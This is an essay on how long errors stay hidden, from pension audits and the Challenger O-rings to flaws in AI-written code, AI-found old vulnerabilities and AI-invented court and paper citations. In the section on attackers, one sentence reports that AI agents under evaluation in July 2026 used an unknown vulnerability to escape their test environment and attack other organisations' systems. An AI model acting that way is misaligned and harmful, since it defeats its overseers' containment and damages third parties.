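People can be backups too. Cook points out that staff constantly adapt to keep a flawed system working, often by choosing from familiar routines. An auditor who reads only the written procedure will miss this. At Eastern Air Lines, whoever stocked the foreman's cabinet with ready-fitted oil seals was making up for a step that the mechanics did not perform. To find such a fault, an auditor can watch the work and ask what would happen if the person who usually compensates for it were away. She could also test this on a day when a mistake would do no damage.

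### Outcomes nobody checks

An error can also do harm without anyone noticing, because the person who made it never learns the result. A surgeon may not hear that a patient's wound became infected if another hospital treated it. The obvious remedy is to re-examine a random sample of finished cases.

Suppose the school authority has 3,000 employees, and an auditor recalculates the pension contributions of 200 of them each year from the original contracts. If the program has underpaid 30 people, she has an 87% chance of including at least one of them in the first year. If it has underpaid only the teacher with the evening post, the chance is under 7%, and the audit would take 15 years on average to reach her. The auditor can improve the odds by concentrating on unusual cases. If she takes half her sample from the 300 employees whose contracts changed that year, and the teacher is among them,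 the chance rises to one in three.

The auditor has to work independently of the original process, because if she reruns the payroll program, she will get the same wrong figure. The Millstone valves are an example of a fresh review succeeding, but we can't infer from one success how often a second review finds what the first one missed.

### Warnings explained away

Sometimes people have evidence of a flaw but misread it, a problem central to the British sociologist Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Turner described an "incubation period" in which events that conflict with people's beliefs about a hazard build up, unnoticed or misunderstood. The period ends when an event makes those beliefs impossible to hold. One disaster he studied was the 1966 collapse of a colliery waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, where local people had complained about the tip beforehand.

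Larouzee and Le Coze think that Reason may have turned Turner's incubation period into his own idea of resident pathogens. A pathogen could in principle be invisible to everyone until the accident, whereas somebody can often see the events in Turner's incubation period but has difficulty recognising what they mean. Turner's view therefore offers more hope of finding errors before they do harm. Hopkins notes that Turner's doctoral thesis aimed to turn hindsight into foresight.

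The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described such misreading in detail in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. Engineers found damage to the rings after several early flights, although the design did not allow for any. They studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and approved further flights. Each safe return seemed to confirm the decision, and the damage came to be treated as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, those involved mostly followed the rules, so an investigator looking for misconduct would have missed the problem.

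A run of safe flights was weaker evidence than it seemed. If a kind of damage leads to disaster on one flight in ten, there is still a 35% chance that ten flights in a row with that damage will all return safely.

An organisation's response to a warning also determines whether anyone discovers the flaw behind it. Reason describes how the sociologist Ron Westrum classified responses as denial, repair or reform, each with two forms. The table applies this classification to the payroll program, supposing a clerk reports that the teacher's contribution looks too low.

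| Response | Form | What the school authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Suppression | Punishes the clerk and deletes her report |
| Denial | Encapsulation | Keeps the clerk but insists that the figure is right |
| Repair | Public relations | Tells staff that there was one small slip, now resolved |
| Repair | Local correction | Corrects the teacher's record and looks no further |
| Reform | Dissemination | Checks everyone with two contracts, and warns the other authorities that use the program |
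| Reform | Reorganisation | Changes how it tests and approves all its software |

Only the two kinds of reform address the false assumption in the code. The local correction is perhaps the most dangerous response, because it helps the teacher, satisfies the clerk and removes the evidence. Westrum connected these responses with three types of organisation: "pathological" ones, which habitually put production before safety, "calculative" ones, which follow the rules, and "generative" ones, which set themselves higher targets than others expect. Reason says that more effective organisations are more likely to choose reform. This does little to help us predict an organisation's response if we can judge its effectiveness only after seeing that response.

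Vaughan's engineers do not fit neatly into the table. They examined the damage repeatedly and did not hide it, but they misinterpreted what they saw.

Reason calls managers' usual defences against bad news "filters". A manager may blame a poor safety record on careless operators, then reassure himself by listing the safety devices in place. Independent reporting bypasses these filters by sending warnings to someone who does not answer to the manager. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter from the University of Glasgow, describes incident reporting as a way to stop routine failures from escalating, and argues that it has to operate at several levels. It adds that political and economic pressure often breaks the reporting chain. In the United States, pilots can report incidents in confidence to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, has no power to penalise them.

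The case of the B-17 bomber suggests that people know a lot about errors before anyone asks them. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined a US Army Air Force laboratory in 1942 and studied why the B-17 had so many crash landings. The switches for the wing flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other. In 1947 two other researchers, Fitts and Jones, reported that practically all pilots, however experienced, sometimes made errors with cockpit controls. According to Read and colleagues, the errors virtually disappeared after this work, although they give no figures.

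Crashes first drew attention to the B-17's switches, so the problem was found only after it had done harm. But Fitts and Jones used accounts from pilots who had made the mistake and survived, and a researcher could have asked pilots for such accounts before the first crash. Anyone who collected only accident reports would have seen a series of individual pilots' mistakes.

Confidential reporting would have helped less in the O-ring case, since the engineers' findings had already reached the people who approved launches. The engineers needed someone who had not approved the earlier flights to review those findings. Such a reviewer may also raise false alarms, and an organisation that stops for every one will do little work. Suppose a plant has 1,000 known flaws, ten of which will contribute to an accident, and a reviewer flags eight of the ten but also a fifth of the harmless ones. Of the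 206 flaws she flags, fewer than one in 25 matters. If each repair is cheap, the plant should make all 206. If each one requires a shutdown, her colleagues will soon start explaining her warnings away.

### How many errors remain?

A safety team also needs to know how many errors these methods have missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of a later catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake's fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of errors in a system.

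Suppose two reviewers check the same document separately. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all the errors, her 20 imply a total of 30. In general,

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors in common,

which here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Between them the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about five remain unseen.

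This estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If both reviewers had found 8 of the same errors instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37.5, with 10 or 11 unseen. If they had found 12 of the same errors, the estimated total would be 25, with two unseen. With the original 10, a standard uncertainty calculation gives a total between the 25 already found and about 36.

The formula also assumes that the reviewers find errors independently and that every error is equally easy for a given reviewer to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Suppose the document contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer would notice, because the errors rest on an assumption both reviewers share. The two lists and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the true total is 50, and 25 errors remain instead of five.

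The estimate is also too low when reviewers are merely less likely to find some errors than others. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each finds 18 easy errors and two hard ones, and they have about 16.4 in common. Nearly all of these are easy errors, and the large overlap makes both reviewers look thorough. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 errors in total. The reviewers have already found almost that many between them, so they would conclude that less than one error remained, when about 16 did.

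The formula can also overestimate the number of errors. If one reviewer checks only the arithmetic and the other checks mainly the wording, they will find few of the same errors. If they find 20 and 15 errors, with only two in common, the formula gives a total of 150, which may be far too high. Reviewers with different training and methods are still a better choice, because together they find more errors and are less likely to miss the same ones, but the estimate based on their results will be unreliable. With more reviewers, statisticians can adjust for some errors being harder to find than others, but not for errors that none of the reviewers could recognise.

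### Planting errors on purpose

Error seeding directly measures how well reviewers find errors. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it for software in the early 1970s. Someone plants known errors in a program without telling the reviewers where they are, and then counts how many the reviewers find. Suppose they find 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 24 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the program probably had about 24 / 0.8 = 30 real errors, of which about six remain. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real bags.

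Planted errors are usually easier to find than real ones, because the person planting them can only use errors she can think of, and the hardest real errors to find are the ones nobody has thought of. Suppose the reviewers find 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones. The 24 real errors they found would then be 40% of 60, leaving 36 undiscovered instead of six. In the payroll example, the colleague who planted errors might change a percentage or delete a check, but she would not plant the assumption that each employee has one contract, because she believed it too.

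Testers can make error seeding a harder test by planting real errors from the past, especially those that took years to find. If today's tools and reviewers could not find the netfilter leak in a copy of the old code, its discovery in 2025 was partly luck, and similar leaks probably remain. Old errors are a biased sample because someone eventually found each of them, and reviewers may also remember the famous ones.

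A check that takes more work is to examine a small part of the program much more thoroughly. Suppose that after the two reviewers finish, a different team takes a random tenth of the program and traces every calculation by hand. If they find three errors that are on neither reviewer's list, the whole program probably contains about 30 such errors. Because this estimate is based on only three errors, the true number could plausibly be as low as six or as high as 90, but even six is more than the capture-recapture estimate of five. The new team's estimate is still likely to be too low because, like the reviewers, they can count only the errors they recognise.

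## Does AI make software flaws last longer or shorter?

Programmers now use AI both to write code, which adds flaws that somebody will have to find later, and to search code for mistakes, which exposes flaws that people have overlooked for years. Both uses are growing. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites Google's report that AI produces 75% of its new code, and several companies have built tools that scan old programs for security holes. Finding flaws faster shortens their lifetime only if somebody then fixes them.

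### Issues in code that AI writes

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) followed problems in AI-written code after programmers had accepted it. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects, each bearing the signature of one of five AI assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin). They checked the code before and after each commit with static analysis tools, which compare a program's text with a list of rules without running the program. They attributed an issue to the AI if it appeared only after the commit, on a line that the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the issue was still in the newest version of the project.

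Of the 484,366 introduced issues counted, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but seldom break it. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, and 4.7% were security issues, which include patterns that are dangerous only in some circumstances. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, and those that did introduced more than 17 on average.

The researchers could trace 464,900 of the issues to the newest version, and 22.7% were still there. The share hardly depends on age.

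| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

People had removed 79% of the issues under three months old. At that pace, almost none would remain after nine months, yet 22.8% did. A mixture of easy and hard errors would produce this pattern, because most issues would disappear within weeks and the rest would stay. However, the age groups come from different periods and projects, so the table doesn't follow a single batch of issues over time.

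AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 fixed, 432,748 introduced), but they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed and about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed.

These figures are weak evidence about hidden errors. Anyone can run the same tools on the same code and list the issues in minutes, so when an unused variable stays for nine months, it is mostly because nobody bothered to remove it. That is closer to a repair delay than a discovery delay. The errors that stay hidden longest are probably those that no tool has a rule for. A static analysis tool would not flag the payroll program's assumption that each employee has one contract, because the code is valid and the tool has no information about the staff.

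An issue can disappear without anyone discovering it. Liu and colleagues count an issue as gone even if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for another reason. In some cases people clearly did notice. In the open-source project Firecrawl, Devin added a reference to a variable that did not exist, which made one function fail whenever it ran, and the maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In another project, Devin left out a time limit on a network request in December 2024, and the omission was still there when the researchers checked.

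Two of the researchers examined 99 issues by hand. They judged 86% to be real problems and found that the software had correctly classified 85% as surviving or gone. Their accuracy figures imply that the software had marked 45 of the 99 as surviving, twice the 22.7% share in the full data. A few commits with very many issues may dominate the full count. If so, more than 22.7% of a typical commit's issues survive.

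Liu and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison. They explain that programmers often use AI without leaving a trace, so any collection of supposedly human commits would include AI code. Human programmers also leave code smells in place for long periods, and the study can't show whether 22.7% is better or worse than the figure for human-written code.

### Is AI code worse than human code?

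Xia and Miller followed the lines that AI tools and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until someone changed or removed them. Their comparison group may have been contaminated. Overall, AI lines were changed about as often as human lines, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for AI lines. AI contributions also introduced more security weaknesses. Each additional ten percentage points of changes that a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of its AI code.

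More corrections could mean that AI code contains more flaws or that people find its flaws sooner. Suppose programmers find and fix 10 flaws in a batch of human code within six months and 15 in an equally large batch of AI code. If the human batch began with 40 flaws and the AI batch with 60, they found a quarter of the flaws in each, and 45 remain in the AI code. If both began with 40, they found the AI code's flaws sooner, and 25 remain. Xia and Miller's data can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows how many flaws the code began with.

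Other researchers do not find AI code less stable. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares AI and human code across 648,959 lines in 215 projects. When the researchers gave equal weight to each pull request (a proposed set of changes), programmers changed AI lines at 0.83 times the rate of human lines. When they gave equal weight to each line, the rates did not differ significantly. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to AI code and 32.5% of those to human code.

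The same three researchers then tested how far such results depend on method by running 88 analyses with different measurement choices (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). Code from assistants that work under a developer's supervision, mainly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would explain. Code from Devin, which works more independently, was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when the researchers treated every line as separate evidence, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the finding about extra corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. The 46% is therefore suggestive, but too uncertain to rely on heavily.

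*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, provides some evidence in AI's favour. It examined more than 60 million bug fixes by human programmers and checked whether an AI had made the previous change to the same file. For all three AI agents analysed, this happened less often than the AI's share of the project's commits would predict. But the test is weak for latent failures, because if a flaw stays hidden while other people edit the file, the test attributes it to whoever edited the file last. The test also leaves out bugs that AI tools fix themselves.

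How AI and human programmers compare on security weaknesses varies by product and programming language. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests seemed to contain a password or other credential written directly into the code, compared with 2.2% for human programmers and 0.5% for both Codex and Cursor. In *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), people introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities studied, but AI's share was unusually high in C# and PHP. Each group's share of vulnerabilities depends on how much code it wrote, so that share doesn't show on its own which group is more careful.

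### Published vulnerabilities from AI code

Some researchers start from known vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* publicly tracks vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. The lab traces each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw, looks for the signature of an AI tool, and uses a language model to judge whether that commit was the cause. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it found 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated high or critical, among 46,831 security advisories. According to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March.

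The lab could link only about 11,200 of the advisories (24%) to a fix, and the 78 make up 0.7% of those. Many AI tools leave no signature, and Hanqing Zhao, one of the lab's researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number was probably five to ten times higher. He gave the example of OpenClaw, a program with more than 300 advisories that seems to be largely AI-written, although only about 20 of the advisories show clear signs of AI. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only about 7%.

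Most AI code is too new for us to conclude that it is unusually safe. Before AI tools became common, people took four years on average to fix vulnerabilities. At that pace, they would find only 11% of the flaws in a piece of code within six months of its writing. The flaws published by March 2026 are the ones that people discovered fastest, which is another instance of unfound-error bias. The rise from six to 35 a month could mean that AI tools are adding more flaws, that people are searching harder, or that more AI code has been in use long enough for its flaws to surface.

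### Old flaws that AI has found

AI has also uncovered flaws much older than any AI-written code. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and servers, that had gone unnoticed for over 27 years. Niels Provos, who wrote the code as a doctoral student, confirmed that the mistake was his. He told reporters that most hackers would have ignored such old code, assuming others had already searched it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. The search, which Anthropic said took two days and about $20,000 of computing, also found several dozen other issues.

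The table lists this discovery with others from 2026.

| Software | What AI tools found | Age |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | One bug that could crash the system | Over 27 years |
| OpenSSL | 12 vulnerabilities, fixed in January | Some dated from 1998 |
| Parts of the Linux kernel | 59 bugs, 33 with CVE numbers | Over eight years on average, three over 20 |
| PHP, a language for websites | One serious vulnerability | Almost 15 years |
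| NGINX, a web server | One critical vulnerability | Since 2015 |

The OpenSSL figures come from TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem*, which credits a tool from AISLE. The last three rows come from ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*, which credits the kernel bugs to a Microsoft researcher and an intern, who spent three months scanning with an unreleased product.

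Journalists choose discoveries like these partly because they are old, so the list exaggerates the typical age. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, looked for the same effect in more than 300,000 public vulnerability records. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 more than doubled, and reports of severe bugs that had survived a decade or more in widely used code became several times as frequent. These records don't prove that AI caused the rise, but few other changes could plausibly have had so large an effect so quickly.

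Faster discovery makes flaws appear to last longer in the records. Suppose developers fix 100 flaws a year with an average age of four years. If an AI scan of their oldest files exposes 20 more with an average age of 12 years, the average rises to 5.3 years, even though flaws have not become harder to find. Comparisons of the lifetimes of flaws fixed in 2026 with those of earlier years will show this effect.

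The kernel bugs Microsoft found had lasted over eight years on average, while vulnerabilities fixed in the kernel before AI tools had lasted 4.7 years. Scanning a backlog produces old flaws even if the tool is not especially good at finding old bugs and the researchers did not choose old parts of the kernel, though either might also have contributed. In the mixture of easy and hard errors described earlier, the average lifetime is about five years, but the errors present in a long-running project at any moment are nearly ten years old on average, because the hard ones accumulate. A tool that picked errors from that stock at random would return mostly old ones.

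Nearly all these cases involve open-source software, where researchers can tell when a flaw was introduced, unlike in closed products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which examines vulnerabilities in the products of companies with early access to Mythos, uses the number of affected releases as a rough substitute for a flaw's age.

### What AI tools still miss

Only a test with known flaws can show what AI tools miss. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes such a test by the security company Forescout. Forescout's researchers built a scanner around Claude models and ran it on ten programs that connect devices to networks, many of them used in industrial and medical equipment. The scanner produced 312 distinct candidates, and testing and review confirmed 99 of them. Of these, 66 were new, and just over half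 of the new ones were of high or critical severity.

The other 33 were among 82 known flaws that researchers used for comparison. The scanner therefore missed 49 of the 82, or 60%. This method is like error seeding, but with real past errors instead of planted ones.

We can also estimate the total number of flaws by capture-recapture, treating the earlier researchers and the scanner as two reviewers. They found 82 and 99 flaws respectively, with 33 in common, which gives an estimate of 82 × 99 / 33 = 246. Together they found 148, so nearly 100 would remain. The estimate could be too low, because Forescout's team wrote the scanner's 32 search rules from records of earlier investigations, which steered it towards familiar kinds of flaw. It could also be too high, because three of the ten programs were not part of Forescout's earlier project and may have had few known flaws to match. Either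 way, the result gives no reason to think that one AI scan finds every flaw in a program.

The scanner did best with memory errors, such as copying more data into a space than it can hold, which break rules that apply to any program. It had more trouble with flaws in logic or design, such as predictable values that should be random. To recognise a logic error, a reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to do, and the code may not contain that information. Compiled programs whose source code was unavailable were also harder, and inspecting them cost about six times as much.

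Practitioners report similar difficulty with AI-written code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who used language models for programming. Respondents found syntax errors easy to fix, but they had trouble diagnosing bugs such as misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases. The payroll program's error is of this kind. An AI reviewer that read only the code would have no more reason than the human colleague did to question the assumption of one contract per person. If the same model wrote and reviewed the code, it might well make the same assumption both times.

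Forescout's figure for missed flaws is unusual. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems by the share of their reported results that prove correct, and explain that nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the systems miss in real software. A tool can therefore score well on their scale and still miss most flaws. TechRadar's claim that such tools catch subtle flaws in logic and timing may hold in particular cases, but twelve successes in OpenSSL don't show how many flaws the tools missed.

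### The repair backlog

Once AI has found a flaw, somebody still has to check the report, write a fix and get it to users. Forescout's automated analysis took about 10 hours, and the validation took about 80. False reports have also become a problem for some projects. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the data-transfer program curl, closed its programme of rewards for bug reports after six years because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up so much of the maintainers' time. Stenberg also said that skilled people using AI were finding deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had caught.

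Measurements of repair time conflict. Bug reports to HackerOne, a company that helps other firms handle them, rose by 76% in a year, and the average time to fix a bug rose from 160 to 230 days, according to Hindustan Times. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix in about 1,400 privately reported vulnerabilities. Private reports often come with a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which the finder may publish, and this may have kept repair times steady. The HackerOne average could rise even if new bugs were fixed as quickly as before, because closing old reports adds long delays to it.

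Measured repair time can also stay the same while a backlog grows, because it includes only finished repairs. Suppose a project's volunteers can repair 10 flaws a month, and AI tools raise the number of reports from 10 to 20 a month. If the volunteers take the newest reports first, each completed repair still takes less than a month, but after a year 120 reports are waiting. If they take the oldest first, a flaw reported at the end of that year will wait 12 months.

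ITPro reports that the developers of the database PostgreSQL postponed its latest version from 29 October to 19 November 2026 to allow time for bug fixes, of which there were 86% more than for the previous version. The three-week delay is short, but it applies to every fix in the release, including those that were ready first.

AI may also speed up repairs. OpenSSL's maintainers adopted some of the fixes that AISLE's process had recommended, and Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 AI agents could patch real vulnerabilities without human help. They also found that repair was the least measured part of the work. AI repairs can also introduce new flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes by AI agents and found that they introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses.

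Even a finished fix may not reach the people who need it. In large companies, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. Manufacturers who build someone else's networking software into their devices may not hear about a fix, because some developers repair flaws without announcing them. SecurityWeek reported this practice in connection with Forescout's earlier study of the same kind of software. Forescout warned that such flaws "tend to be rediscovered again and again".

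One of the devices in the recent Forescout test was a discontinued wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business. The scanner found seven flaws specific to it, including administrator credentials that the owner can't change. Nobody is left to write a patch, so the only remedies are to replace the device or isolate it from the network. For devices like this, AI can reduce the discovery delay to a few hours, but it doesn't speed up the repair.

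### Attackers can search too

People other than security researchers have these tools too. ITPro reports that an AI platform called Xint identified the NGINX flaw first and that several teams found it independently. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. If AI leads many searchers to the same flaw at about the same time, that rate will rise, and a defender who finds a flaw will have less reason to assume that attackers don't know about it.

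Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders some time. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners. But Lbath and colleagues found that within months of AI agents first working unaided, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could find and confirm vulnerabilities similarly independently. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and attack other organisations' systems.

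Faster searching on both sides helps attackers if repairs don't keep up. Suppose defenders find each flaw at a rate of 0.24 a year, attackers find it at a tenth of that rate, and repairs take three months. Attackers use about 10% of flaws before they are repaired. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, the share rises to 14%, because attackers are more likely to find a flaw while it is being repaired. If the extra reports also stretch repairs to a year, the share reaches 28%.

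Reports disagree on whether attackers are acting faster. According to Hindustan Times, Sergej Epp, the security chief at Sysdig, calculated that the average time from a flaw's publication to an attack fell from 847 days eight years ago to 23 days last year, and that most attacks this year came within a day. Lbath and colleagues find no noticeable shift. If Epp groups flaws by the year of their publication, his figures exaggerate the fall, because flaws published in 2025 have not been public long enough to show delays as long as 847 days. Qu's figures for recent kernel bugs have the same problem.

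### Old code and new code

For old code, AI has almost certainly shortened the time until discovery, at least for memory errors in popular open-source programs. Many of the flaws found in 2026 might otherwise have stayed hidden for years more. The total lifetime of flaws has shortened less because repairs have not become noticeably faster, and devices without a vendor may not benefit at all. How long the surge of discoveries will last is also uncertain. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear sign of mature software running out of flaws and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits, although those audits missed the OpenBSD bug.

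It is too early to say whether AI makes flaws in new code last longer or shorter, because large numbers of AI commits date only from mid-2025, while flaws in earlier software lasted four years on average. The comparisons with human code do not show that a flaw lasts longer because an AI wrote it. Automated checks before release may remove some flaws within hours, but these would not appear in vulnerability records because they never receive CVE numbers.

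The quantity of new code is a clearer reason for concern. In the long run, the number of hidden flaws equals the number added each year multiplied by their average lifetime in years. If programmers add 1,000 flaws a year and each lasts four years on average, there are 4,000 at any time. If AI helps them write twice as much code of the same quality, they add 2,000 flaws a year, and the average lifetime has to fall to two years to keep the total at 4,000. AI tools might achieve that for memory errors. There is no evidence yet that they have shortened the lifetime of mistaken assumptions about facts outside the code, like the one in the payroll program.

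## How long before wrong AI advice and automated decisions come to light?

Researchers can date a software flaw because programmers save every change they make, but nobody keeps a similar record of advice. If an AI system tells a patient that a rash is harmless, or refuses somebody a loan, the discovery delay depends on whether the result reaches a person who can recognise the mistake. An opponent in court has a strong reason to look for mistakes. A saver whose pension grows slowly after bad advice may blame the stock market, and a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid.

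### Citations that an opponent checks

On 1 March 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the judge that they could not find some of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) on 22 June, 14 weeks after the airline's lawyers raised the problem.

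The check worked because the other side has to answer a brief. Its lawyers look up the cases, and they gain if a cited case doesn't exist. The judge can still disregard an invented case before ruling, so the harm is mostly wasted time, fines and embarrassment.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025, in a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He had found 712 by December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

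The quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the unfinished fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that there weren't many cases, all things considered. However, the decline may be smaller than it looks because of unfound-error bias. The counts for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. If Charlotin assigns each case to the date of the court's decision, about a quarter of the older ones were added late. If a quarter of the decisions from the third quarter of 2026 were also still missing in November, the true count for that quarter would be about 500, and the counts would not have fallen by then.

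The database also includes only errors that somebody had a reason to report. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Suppose a tenant uses a chatbot to draft her defence against eviction, and it leaves out her strongest argument. The landlord's lawyer may well notice, but he has no reason to mention it. The tenant loses, the deadline for an appeal passes, and she concludes that the law was against her.

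### A reader who knew the books

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the department's system for enforcing the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed, according to correspondence the department later released (DEWR, 2025). Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It had also given a false title to an article by another scholar, Terry Carney, and used the article to support a design recommendation, although according to the journalist Carney argued against that kind of policy. Fortune (2025) identifies the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University and reports another error, an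 invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

The department learned of Rudge's discovery 49 days after the date on the report. It had already accepted and published the report, so presumably nobody there had looked up the books. Rudge worked in the same field and knew what his colleagues had written.

Deloitte delivered a corrected version 35 days later, on 26 September. Its staff had apologised quickly but described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. The department's deputy secretary complained on 8 September that nobody had told her department that generative AI was the likely cause. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about a fifth of the contract's original value, which CFO Dive reports was about A$440,000. Deloitte repaid it. Deloitte (2025) admitted in its 14 October apology that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

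The money and the footnotes were easy to put right. Deloitte maintains that its findings and recommendations did not depend on the errors, and DEWR (2025) said on its website that the update made a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. But Deloitte also had to rewrite its summary of Amato, the court case that ended an earlier benefits scheme known as Robodebt. If a recommendation relied on an article that argues the opposite, correcting the article's title does not fix the reasoning.

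### Papers that reviewers had already passed

Invented citations can also get past peer review, which should be a closer check than consultants' reports receive. Fortune (2026) reported in January that GPTZero, a Canadian company, had found them in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference held the previous December. Three or more reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero, which sells the tool it used, scanned 4,841 papers (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*), so it found invented citations in about 1% of them.

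Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, later built a program that looks up every reference in several bibliographic databases and searches the web for those it can't find. They counted a reference as invented only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong, and ignored slips such as a wrong year. By this measure, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two likely invented references in 2025. The gap between 1% and 5% probably reflects different standards of proof as well as different tools, but it suggests that the first search missed many cases.

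Other fields show the same recent rise from a low level. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of them came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, and the number at one conference rose from three to 17 in a year. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but listed as its authors well-known researchers in the field who had not written it. A reviewer who recognised the title and the names would have had no reason to check further.

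In these cases, errors came to light between a few weeks and well over a year after publication. The delay arose because nobody had the job of checking, even though checking is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's 4,841 papers for about four cents each, or less than $200 in total. Authors can still correct a reference list, but reversing a paper's acceptance is harder, particularly when, as Fortune points out, a strong showing at NeurIPS can lead directly to a job offer.

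Citations are also the easiest part of a paper to check, since a cited work either exists or it doesn't. Russinovich and colleagues chose them for that reason, noting that judging technical claims often takes an expert. A paper with invented citations may therefore also contain unsupported claims from the same AI system that no program can look up. In the earlier model, invented references are easy errors, so their discovery rate is a poor guide to that of hard errors.

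### Health advice

Patients usually learn whether they got better, but not whether the advice they took made a difference. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who received the advice with similar people who didn't. A few have now done this for AI advice given to patients or their clinicians, following both groups afterward.

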